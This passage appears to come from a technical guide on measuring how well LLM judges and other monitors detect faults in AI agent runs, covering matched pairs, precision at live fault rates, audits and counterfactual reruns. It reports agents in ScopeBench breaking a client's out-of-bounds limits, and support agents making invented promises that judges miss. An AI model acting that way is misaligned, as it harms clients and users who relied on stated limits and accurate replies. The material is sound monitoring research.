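The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its Δ was −0.01, but its F1 was 0.85, about the same as flagging every run would give when three-quarters of them are faulty. In 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, it named the step with the planted fault. Always naming the same step would be correct in at most 100 of the 300 faulty runs. The judge's output therefore evidently contained some information about the faults that its yes-or-no verdict did not reflect. Mohammadi tested only one prompt with this model, so the cause could be the prompt or the model's size.

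### What the judge reads and what it has to do

The reply-only judge and the step judge differed in both instructions and inputs. To separate the two effects, Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of instructions and inputs with the 14B model. The model also judged the 41 clean parents missing from the first test, so every fault was paired with a clean parent.

| Judge reads | Instruction | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
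|---|---|---|---|---|
| request and reply | judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| request and reply | check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| full log | judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| full log | check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Whatever its instruction, the judge needed the log to find faults that leave the reply unchanged. The instruction accounts for the difference between 0.69 and 1.00. When the judge had the log but was instructed to report only problems evident from the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds that lacked a check or had the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 invented products, and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. It seems to flag serious payment errors without being instructed to, but not lesser procedural ones.

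Neither instruction solved the problem of invented promises. Δ for these promises was 0.26 when the judge had the log and assessed the reply, and 0.18 when it checked each step. This difference could be due to chance. A separate check that compares each statement in the reply with the tool results might do better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

### Voting does not remove shared mistakes

The majority vote took about 30 seconds per run instead of 10, and it found 84% of the faults instead of 86%. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those, none of the three answers flagged the run. Flagging a run whenever at least one answer flagged it would have raised recall on invented promises from 16% to 36%, with false alarms on 2% of clean runs. Mohammadi chose that rule after seeing the votes, so it needs testing on new runs.

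Combining different models may not help much either. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the best of six judges had a Δ of 0.81, and all six together reached only about 0.85 because they tended to miss the same faults.

### Weaker results on the agent's own mistakes

Mohammadi also had the 14B model run the support desk itself in 60 cases. The rule checker and a check of the outcome flagged 13 of these runs, all because the agent stopped too early. The same model then judged the runs, once with the log and the instruction to check each step, and once with only the request and reply:

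| Judge | Flagged, of the 13 faulty runs | Flagged, of the other 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, check each step | 6 | 4 |
| Request and reply, judge the reply | 11 | 18 |

The first judge found 44 of the 50 planted early stops. Each of these ends with a message that the agent is still looking into the request, which suggests the work is unfinished. In the seven natural cases this judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution.

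The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but it may have been responding to the type of order rather than to the fault. Ten of the 13 involve orders that the shop had already refunded, and in the first test this judge flagged 10 of 16 correct runs of that kind. Here the agent failed on all ten such orders, so there are no correct runs of that kind for comparison. Some of the other 47 runs may also be faulty, because the rule checker used for labeling cannot detect two of the six fault types.

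The sample is small and comes from one environment, and both models are small. When the reply is unchanged, the zero for a judge that sees only the reply will hold for any model, but the other figures could be quite different for a larger model or another task.

### Matched pairs in other studies

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* tests judges on agents that work with health records, comparing 416 faulty runs with their clean parents. Judges that read only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. Their Δ was about zero even for faults that changed the answer, presumably because a wrong laboratory value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge without the record. Showing judges the tool calls helped, and adding the record system's responses raised Δ by a further 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and lowered Δ for misreported values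 by 0.18.

The six judges rank differently by recall than by Δ. gpt-oss 120B had the highest recall, flagging 96% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 14% of the clean ones, and its Δ was 0.77. Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the faulty runs and 3% of the clean ones, and had a higher Δ of 0.81.

In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested judges that review planned actions before they run. Each faulty plan differed from its clean twin in one action. When their main judge reviewed two actions at a time, it rejected 80% of the faulty plans and 19% of the clean ones. When it reviewed eight at a time, it rejected 97% of the faulty plans and 94% of the clean ones. Δ fell from 0.60 to 0.04, but recall alone would make the longer review look better. Han and colleagues traced much of the drop in Δ to missing tool results, which don't exist until the actions run. Supplying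 these results raised Δ for eight actions to 0.49.

A detector can also have a Δ of zero because it never raises a flag. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two language models checked reports on computer networks. Both accepted all 6 clean reports and all 24 copies with a planted defect, so they had no false alarms and a Δ of zero. A simple checker with rules for the four kinds of defect rejected all 24 defective copies.

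Papers use "paired discrimination" for different scales. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the share of pairs in which a judge scores a flawed clinical note below its clean version, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. Voting and rewording the prompt did not make the judges usable for omissions, but listing the facts in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note did.

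### Making sure the pair differs only in the fault

A high Δ shows that the detector responds to the edit, but the edit may have changed more than the researcher intended. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, requires each edit to be small, plausible and confined to one place, so that judges cannot rely on length or style.

In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the amount refunded differed from the amount stated in the reply, because the injector had kept the original reply. The real agent, by contrast, stated the amount it had paid in all 20 of its refund replies. A judge with the log could therefore find these faults by comparing the two amounts. It probably didn't rely on that cue alone, because it also flagged all 25 skipped checks in which the amounts matched.

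Harmless edits are another control. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* includes 60 runs in which the only change was the order of some fields or an extra zero after a decimal. These edits had little effect on the judges, so editing alone does not explain their results.

### Controls for natural faults

Natural faults have no clean parents, but someone can correct the faulty step and give the detector both versions. Software repositories already contain such pairs, because they keep a function with a security flaw alongside its repaired version. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 language models on 1,000 pairs. They subtract the share of pairs in which a model flags only the repaired version from the share in which it flags only the flawed one, which is the same calculation as Δ. Here are four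 of the models:

| Model | Flags only the flawed version | Flags only the repaired version | Flags both | Δ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 2% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 4% | 53% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 2% | 53% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 11% | 44% | 0.10 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have the same F1, but Grok's Δ is more than twice as high. Qwen3-8B gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also gets many more backwards, which suggests that more of its successes are luck. For 37 of the 68 models, Δ was indistinguishable from zero.

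In corrected pairs, length can reveal which version is faulty. The repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that always called the shorter version faulty would identify the flawed one more often than most detectors. Adding a missing eligibility check to an agent's log would create the same cue. Including corrections that remove or replace a step therefore helps.

Two further problems are specific to agent runs. First, a failed run often has several errors, so a copy with one of them corrected may still be faulty, and a detector that flags both versions may be right. Checking only whether the detector flags the corrected step avoids this problem. Second, the later steps may no longer fit the corrected one. Ending both logs at the corrected step solves this for detectors that don't need to read the later steps.

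A developer who can't make corrected copies can compare failed and successful runs of the same task by the same agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows why the task has to be the same. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never reads the runs and scores each attempt with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Its AUROC within each task is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score.

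Pair every failed run with every successful one, and let w be the share of pairs in which both runs have the same task and agent. Then

AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks).

In the example, w is 18%. In a set of 80,036 programming runs, it was only 0.025%, so the overall AUROC measured almost nothing about how well a predictor could tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run had an AUROC of 0.69 overall but 0.54 within tasks. After 20 turns, its AUROC was 0.75 overall and 0.65 within tasks.

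Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failed runs, but the same calculation works for faulty runs. It is a weaker control than a clean parent because two attempts at the same task can differ in many ways besides the fault. It also requires tasks with mixed results, and only 22% of the combinations of task and model in the programming set had both a success and a failure.

If each task has only one run, w is zero and the overall AUROC cannot show whether a detector uses anything from the run. The remaining control is a baseline that uses only the request. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) built one for mathematics problems, using each problem's text, topic and difficulty level and the name of the model solving it. The baseline predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's attempt raised this to 0.85, a difference that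 could be due to chance. For a fault detector, the developer can train the same kind of baseline on customers' requests and the fault labels. If the detector does no better than this baseline, the test gives no evidence that using the agent's decisions helps.

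## Predicting how the detector will do on real runs

A detector can respond to real faults and still raise mostly false alarms in deployment, because precision depends on how common faults are. Test sets often contain far more faults than live traffic. In the Evaluation Agent's test, Du and colleagues planted faults in 60% of the decisions, while only 11% of the stages in RAGLog's natural test runs were faulty.

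### Precision at another fault rate

Let π be the fault rate, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. A share πR of all decisions are faulty and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F are clean and flagged. Therefore

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The Evaluation Agent has a recall of 0.907 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are faulty, it flags 45 of those and 95 of the 950 clean ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags are correct. Here is the same calculation for other fault rates:

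| Fault rate | Correct flags per 1,000 decisions | False alarms per 1,000 decisions | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the test) | 544 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 181 | 80 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The detector's recall (R) and false-alarm rate (F) are the same in every row. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by R/F, which is about 9 here. At a 5% fault rate, the odds start at 1 to 19, so a flag raises them to about 9 to 19. Halving the false-alarm rate would double R/F. Better recall could raise the ratio by at most a tenth, because recall is already above 0.9.

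These predictions depend on the accuracy of the measured rates. The test had only 50 clean decisions, so the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 3% to 22%, and precision at a 5% fault rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.59.

### No false alarms in 100 clean runs

Even a detector that flags no clean runs in testing may have low precision on real runs. On the simulated support desk, Mohammadi's step judge found 86% of the planted faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. A false-alarm rate of zero would give it a precision of 1.00 at any fault rate, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At 3.6%, its precision would be only 0.55 if 5% of runs were faulty.

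Assuming its recall is 86%, the judge would have to check about 735 clean runs without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that its precision is at least 0.90 at a 5% fault rate. At a 1% fault rate, it would need about 3,800.

Those runs should also come from the real agent instead of a script. When a language model ran the desk, the same judge flagged 6 of 13 faulty runs and 4 of the other 47, which would give a precision of about 0.22 at a 5% fault rate. The sample is small, but the results suggest that moving from scripted to natural runs could matter more than sampling error.

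### Choosing a threshold

Changing only the threshold can change which of two detectors has the higher F1. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs that experts have labelled as successes or failures. At a threshold of 0.5, the decision model Kev-4B had the highest F1 for recognising successful runs, with 88% recall and 65% precision. The generative language models classified fewer runs as successful, with recall between 35% and 65% and precision between 77% and 89%.

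But Kev-4B was no better at telling successes from failures. Its AUROC of 0.887 was similar to that of two competitors and slightly below that of two others. At a threshold high enough to match the 82% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell to 29%.

An operator can instead choose the threshold from costs. Suppose a missed fault costs L and a false alarm costs C. If a decision has a probability s of being faulty, passing it costs sL on average and flagging it costs (1 − s)C. Flagging is cheaper when

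s > C / (C + L).

For example, if a wrong refund costs the shop €57 on average and a false alarm costs €3 of a reviewer's time, the threshold is 3/(3 + 57), or 0.05. If the detector holds the refund until someone has reviewed it, a false alarm also delays a correct refund. If this delay raises the cost of a false alarm to €20, the threshold becomes 20/(20 + 57), or 0.26. The same detector may therefore need different thresholds for reviewing logs and blocking actions.

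The rule needs a probability that is accurate for live traffic. Suppose a detector's scores are accurate probabilities on a test set where 60% of decisions are faulty. In live traffic where only 5% are faulty, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.03, because the overall odds of a fault are 28 times lower.

Many detectors produce scores that are not probabilities, but an operator can still compare thresholds by counting errors. For example, a detector might find 80% of faults with a 4.4% false-alarm rate at one threshold, and all of them with a 26.7% false-alarm rate at a looser one. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are faulty, the looser threshold finds 20 more faults and raises 200 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 decisions are faulty, it finds 2 more faults and raises 220 more false alarms, so a miss would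 have to be more than 110 times as bad.

Reviewers' time also limits how many faults they can catch. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, 500 of them faulty, and the reviewers can read 200. The Evaluation Agent would flag about 1,400 decisions, and a random 200 of those would contain about 65 faults. Reviewing the 200 decisions with the highest scores would be better, provided that higher scores mean more faults. Even with a perfect detector, the reviewers would see only 40% of the faults. The useful test result for this team is the number of faults in the top 2% of scores, which F1 at another threshold does not measure.

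If the 200th decision on the list still has a fault probability above C/(C + L), reviewing more decisions would be worthwhile. If the probability drops below that value earlier in the list, the reviewers should stop there and use the remaining time to check a random sample.

### Estimating the fault rate from the flag rate

Operators also want to know how many decisions are faulty, for example to see whether an agent is getting worse. An estimate based on the share of flagged decisions depends on the detector. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three classifiers to measure how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. On the same 10,276 reasoning traces, the classifiers gave rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Much of the spread comes from differing definitions, since one classifier counted any mention of the hint and another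 counted the hint only when it was a reason for the answer.

The flag rate equals the fault rate only when there are as many false alarms as misses. The two were nearly equal in the Evaluation Agent's own test, where there were 75 faults and it raised 73 flags. If 5% of decisions were faulty, it would flag 14% of decisions.

Wang and colleagues compared the success rates that 30 judges gave smartphone agents with the rates from human labels. Judges with higher balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) had smaller errors, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Precision had no clear relation to the size of the error (−0.22, with an interval that includes zero). About half of these runs succeeded, so mistakes on successes and failures counted about equally. When 95% of decisions are clean, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall, so balanced accuracy is probably a weaker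 guide.

If R and F are known, the flag rate can be corrected. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the flag rate p:

p = πR + (1 − π)F, and therefore π = (p − F) / (R − F).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and estimates R and F from a labelled calibration set. For the Evaluation Agent, a flag rate of 14% gives (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.907 − 0.10), or about 5%.

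The estimated fault rate is very sensitive to F when faults are rare. If the Evaluation Agent's actual false-alarm rate were 3.3%, the low end of its interval, the same flag rate would imply that 12% of decisions are faulty. If it were 14% or more, the flags could all be false alarms. Fifty clean decisions are therefore far too few to estimate F precisely enough.

Dividing by R − F also magnifies every error when the detector is weak. Fiedler notes that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(R − F)², so halving R − F roughly doubles the width of the interval (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Fiedler recommends reporting R − F before anyone relies on a corrected rate.

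The correction is useless when a detector never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate failed none of 100 generated conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With p = 0, the formula estimates a fault rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

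The LLM judge connected to that gate had flagged many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. The notes had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only after a crash, a missing response or a broken hard-coded rule. Recall measured on the judge's notes would therefore have been badly misleading about the gate, so R and F should be measured on the output that people act on.

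### Error rates that change from run to run

The correction assumes that R and F are the same on live runs as on the calibration set. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive what happens when they are not. Let R* and F* be the rates on the new runs. With unlimited data, the estimated fault rate is still off by

[π(R* − R) + (1 − π)(F* − F)] / (R − F).

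Suppose the Evaluation Agent's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15% on a new agent's runs, while 5% of decisions are still faulty. The corrected estimate is then 10.9%, more than twice the true rate. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10% but recall drops from 0.91 to 0.50, the estimate is 2.5%. The five-point rise in the false-alarm rate therefore causes a larger error than the 41-point drop in recall.

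Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the judge. They gave the correction the exact average error rates from the calibration runs, so those rates had no sampling error. The estimated success rates were still off by up to 0.245, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Estimates that used a random human audit had a bias below 0.003. The test is semi-synthetic, and the 0.245 depends on how different the simulated agents were, so the result doesn't establish how large the error typically is.

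Run length is one possible cause of such changes. Ameur and colleagues report that three judges on AgentRewardBench recognised 84–88% of successful runs in the shortest third but only 18–48% in the longest. If these judges were used as fault detectors, each success they failed to recognise would be a false alarm, so their false-alarm rates would be 12–16% on the shortest runs and 52–82% on the longest. The recognition figures come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues neither identify nor reran, and they warn that length alone may not explain the drop.

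Other studies measured the effect of length directly. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges' accuracy was fairly stable on runs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Fan and colleagues' judges also did worse on long runs, though a version of Gemini that reasons before answering held up relatively well. Because the effect differs between judges, a team should measure it for its own.

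The share of faults a detector catches also depends on which agent produced the runs. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) reanalysed 1,106 AgentRewardBench runs and found that one judge based on GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. Li then gave three judges the code changes that 35 coding agents had submitted for 250 software issues. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed changes, so its recall as a fault detector would range from 98% for one agent to 31% for another.

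All three judges accepted more failures from the stronger agents, even on the same issues. Upgrading an agent could therefore make its remaining failures harder to detect. The labels came from software tests, which may have rejected some acceptable changes. If this happened more often to stronger agents, it could explain the difference. A separate model disputed the label on 23% of the failed changes that most judges had accepted, but it did so about equally often for strong and weak agents, which is some evidence against this explanation.

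Correcting the judges' results with error rates measured on an agent's previous version made comparisons between versions much less accurate. Uncorrected, the judges misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 percentage points on average. The correction raised this error to 19.5 points. On AgentRewardBench, applying rates from one agent to another raised the error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The larger increase for code is partly due to weak judges, since the median R − F was only 0.19 to 0.38. In Li's simulations, correction would also have increased the error of a judge with stable error rates, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 5.

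Error rates can also change because the judge and the labels apply different criteria. In customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, rejected 350 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached the correct database state. Almost a third of its explanations cited a written rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, while GPT-4o did it much less often. The final check did not cover this rule, so the judge's apparent false alarms may include real breaches of procedure. Because of these rejections, the judge confidently ranked GPT-4o above Claude on the retail tasks, even though Claude had the higher success rate there.

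Correction can still work when the calibration data cover the live runs. Ameur and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- The error rates depend only on recorded features of a run, such as its length and type of task, and on whether the run is faulty.
- The calibration set contains faulty and clean examples for every combination of features that occurs in live traffic.
- The detector does better or worse than guessing within each combination, so that R − F is never zero.

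The operator can then correct each group of runs separately and average the results. In the four-agent simulation, this was about as accurate as the human audit, but it used exact error rates for each kind of run. Estimating those rates takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, task and number of tool calls, and required five labelled examples of each outcome in a group. Increasing the calibration set from 600 to 4,800 labels raised the share of target runs covered from 21% to 80% and reduced the average error from 0.188 to 0.077. Auditing a random 12% of the target runs gave an error of about 0.02.

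### Auditing a random sample

An audit avoids the assumption about stable error rates by labelling some of the live decisions themselves:

1. Choose a population, such as every decision an agent made in one week, and fix the number of labels in advance.
2. Divide the decisions into flagged and unflagged, then draw a random sample from each group with a known probability. Every decision must have some chance of selection.
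3. Mix the samples and hide the detector's verdicts and the name of the agent's model. Reviewers then apply the written definition of a fault.
4. Weight each label by one divided by its probability of selection.
5. Calculate the fault rate, precision, recall and false-alarm rate from the weighted counts, with intervals.
6. Repeat the audit after any change to the agent, its tools or the detector.

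Suppose a detector flags 1,400 of 10,000 decisions. Reviewers read 100 flagged decisions and 400 unflagged ones:

| Group | Decisions | Labelled | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 100 | 32 | 14 | 448 |
| Unflagged | 8,600 | 400 | 2 | 21.5 | 43 |

The estimated fault rate is 491/10,000, or 4.9%. Precision is 32%, recall is 448/491, or 91%, and the false-alarm rate is 952/9,509, or 10%. Without weights, the fault rate would appear to be 34/500, or 6.8%, and recall 32/34, or 94%.

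Recall is the least certain of these figures because the number of missed faults is estimated from only two found in the unflagged sample. The 95% interval for that number runs from about 5 to 154. Even if the count of 448 caught faults were exact, recall could be between 74% and 99%.

The best way to divide the labels depends on whether the goal is to measure the fault rate or recall. Ameur and colleagues recommend sampling each group in proportion to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the expected fraction of faulty decisions in that group. This gives the most precise estimate of the fault rate, and here it would split the 500 labels roughly equally. For the most precise estimate of recall, about nine-tenths of the labels should go to unflagged decisions.

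A statistical model can make the audit more efficient. It predicts the probability of a fault for every decision, and the labels correct its errors:

estimated fault rate = average over all decisions of [mᵢ + (Aᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)].

Here mᵢ is the prediction for decision i, and φᵢ is the probability that the decision is selected for labelling. Aᵢ is 1 if reviewers labelled the decision and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ is 1 if it is faulty and 0 otherwise. If the predictions are too low, the labelled decisions raise the estimate by the right amount on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even with a poor model, as long as mᵢ never depends on decision i's own label.

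Stopping the audit as soon as the interval looks convincing makes the interval unreliable. In one simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only about 54% of the repetitions. Ameur and colleagues describe a wider interval, called a confidence sequence, that stays valid under repeated checks.

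The accuracy of the labels also depends on the reviewers. In the food-ordering study, two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 of them and the other in 9. Zhang and colleagues judged that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. It would help to have two people read every unflagged item in the sample, because one missed fault there can represent many in the full population.

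Some teams monitor a detector by rerunning it on an old set of labelled runs. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the detector but not a change in its accuracy on a new agent's runs. To compare two versions of an agent, Li recommends labelling both versions' results on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judges' verdicts to the human labels narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only about 5%, so the judges saved little work.

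### How ScopeBench audited its judge

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look for security holes in a client's website. The client puts some systems or actions out of bounds, and the agent can reach its goal only by breaking those limits. The agent proves success by submitting a secret code, so a submitted code also proves a violation. This check caught 227 of 1,440 runs. An LLM judge read the other 1,213 runs for tool calls that broke the rules and flagged 331.

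One expert then labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs, which gives a precision of 72%, and in none of the unflagged ones. The judge passed 50 of the 64 clean runs in the sample, a specificity of 78%. But flagged runs made up half of the sample and only 27% of the population, and weighting for this difference raises the specificity to 90.5%.

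Caldwell and colleagues report a recall of 100% (36 out of 36), but they checked only 50 of the 882 unflagged runs for missed violations. Finding none in 50 is compatible with a rate of up to 7%, or about 63 missed violations among the 882. The weighted audit gives an estimate of about 238 violations among the flagged runs, so recall could be as low as about 79%.

Caldwell and colleagues also used the audit for a Rogan–Gladen correction, which lowers the overall violation rate from 39% to about 32%. They treat the corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis and lead with the uncorrected ones. For all the runs together, the correction gives the same rate as weighting the audit directly. For individual models, it assumes that the judge has the same false-alarm rate on each. The judge flagged 16 (9.3%) of the runs it read from a model called Trinity, slightly less than the assumed false-alarm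 rate of 9.5%. The correction therefore counts all 16 as false alarms and raises the share of Trinity's runs without a violation from 86.7% to 95.6%. Some of the 16 may well be real violations, and labelling them all would take little time.

In an earlier set of 100 labelled runs, most of the judge's false alarms were on borderline cases. Five people reviewed each run, and the majority decided the label. The judge flagged 9 of the 26 runs that the majority considered clean, so its specificity was only 65%. It passed 10 of the 11 runs that all five reviewers considered clean, but only 7 of the 15 in which one or two reviewers saw a violation.

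The false-alarm rate of such a judge therefore depends on how many borderline runs an agent produces, so a new model or vaguer rules could change the rate even if the judge stays the same. An audit with a single reviewer, like the one of the 1,213 runs, cannot separate the judge's clear mistakes from cases that experts would dispute. Having several people label at least the apparent false alarms would show how many there are of each kind.

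## Testing a flagged decision by changing it and rerunning

An auditor who labels a decision as faulty is still judging it from the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished log cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened in the same run. A developer who can restart the agent partway through a run can test the difference:

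1. Restore the state just before the flagged decision, including the conversation, the tools and any databases.
2. Replace the decision with a different one.
3. Let the same agent continue from there, several times.
4. Compare its success rate with the rate from the same point when the original decision stays in place.

This test is close to the definition of a decisive error, except that the agent actually takes the later steps instead of someone imagining them.

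### What a rerun can and cannot show

In the flight booking example, suppose the developer corrects step 2 so that the agent copies the June flights. The agent then buys the right ticket. If the developer instead adds the missing fare check at step 6, the agent still buys a ticket for July. Both decisions were faulty, but only the misreading at step 2 affected the outcome.

A rerun shows whether a decision affected the outcome, not whether it was sound when the agent made it. Adding the eligibility check to the refund run would not change the outcome, because the customer was entitled to the money. Qi and colleagues found that agents repair many of their own mistakes, so correcting one of those in a rerun may make no difference either. An agent might also sensibly choose the most reliable tool and then fail because that tool timed out. Choosing a different tool would rescue the run without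 showing that the original choice was a mistake.

Correcting a fault can make the measured result worse. For example, removing a leak of test data can lower a pipeline's final accuracy, so a developer who judged the change by accuracy alone would reject it.

### How DoVer tests a hypothesis

Ma and colleagues, who had found many of the Who&When labels doubtful, built DoVer ("do-then-verify") to run such tests automatically. It works in four stages:

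1. A language model splits the log of a failed run into trials. Each trial begins when the agents make or revise a plan.
2. For each trial, the model proposes one hypothesis, which names an agent, a step and a reason for the failure.
3. The model turns the hypothesis into an edit. DoVer edits only messages from the orchestrator, the agent that plans the work and assigns it, so the edit is a new plan or a new instruction to another agent.
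4. DoVer loads the saved state at that step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

The published Who&When logs contain only messages, which are not enough to restore the state, so Ma and colleagues collected new failed runs. They tested Magentic-One on web tasks from AssistantBench and GAIA, and a second team of agents on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems:

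| Tasks | Failed runs | Edited trials | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, tasks in Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, other easy tasks | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

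DoVer turned 18% to 28% of failed trials into successes on the web tasks and 49% on GSMPlus. These are shares of trials, not of all failed tasks, and each web task had 2.5 to 4 edited trials on average. On GSMPlus, DoVer produced no edit for 73 of the 214 failures. Ma and colleagues explain that the model sometimes wrongly concluded there was no mistake.

The last four columns show what happened to the hypotheses. DoVer confirmed or refuted about 30% to 60% of them, depending on the tasks. An edited run can fail because the hypothesis was wrong, but also because the agents never carried out the edit. To tell these apart, a language model compares the logs before and after the edit and decides whether the agents followed it. Another check counts how many of up to five milestones, taken from a human solution, the new run reached. The rules are:

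- **Confirmed:** at least two of the three reruns succeed.
- **Partly confirmed:** fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and get about one milestone further.
- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit without getting that much further.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, which the agent had already opened. The edit required the agent to open the file. The agent did so, but the runs still failed. In an inconclusive case, the edit required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues later gave the agent a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its PDF handling, after which DoVer's edits solved this task and two others.

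"Refuted" is a strong word for some of these results. If a run contains two serious errors, correcting one may not get the agents any further, even if the hypothesis about that error was right.

### Unchanged reruns as a control

Agents vary from run to run, so some failed runs would succeed on a second try without any edit. Ma and colleagues report no reruns with the original message unedited, so it is hard to say how many of the successes the edits caused.

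The success rate on the first attempt gives a rough idea of how often a rerun would succeed by luck. Magentic-One failed 26 of the 28 AssistantBench tasks, so luck probably explains few of its later successes. On GSMPlus, the agents failed only 214 of 2,400 problems. Some of those failures may have been bad luck on problems the agents can usually solve, so the 49% may include many runs that would have succeeded on a rerun without any repair.

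Suppose 20% of unchanged reruns succeed and 35% of edited ones do. The estimated effect of the edit is 15 percentage points, and four out of seven successes after the edit would have happened anyway. With 100 reruns of each kind, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 3 to 27 points. With 20 of each, it runs from −12 to 42 points, so the edit might be harmful.

A single success is weak evidence that an edit helped. If unchanged reruns succeed 20% of the time, an edit that does nothing still has a 49% chance of producing at least one success in three reruns. DoVer requires two successes out of three, which a useless edit would achieve 10% of the time. But an edit that raises the success rate to 35% would meet that requirement only 28% of the time. If half of unchanged reruns succeed, DoVer would confirm half of all useless edits.

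Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the control into the score. A language model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. Its score is

success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action,

with five continuations for each, all from the same step. Starting from the same step matters because an early restart gives the agent a new chance at every later decision. The runs come from a simulated back office of an online shop. Before changing anything, the program replays the recorded actions and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte.

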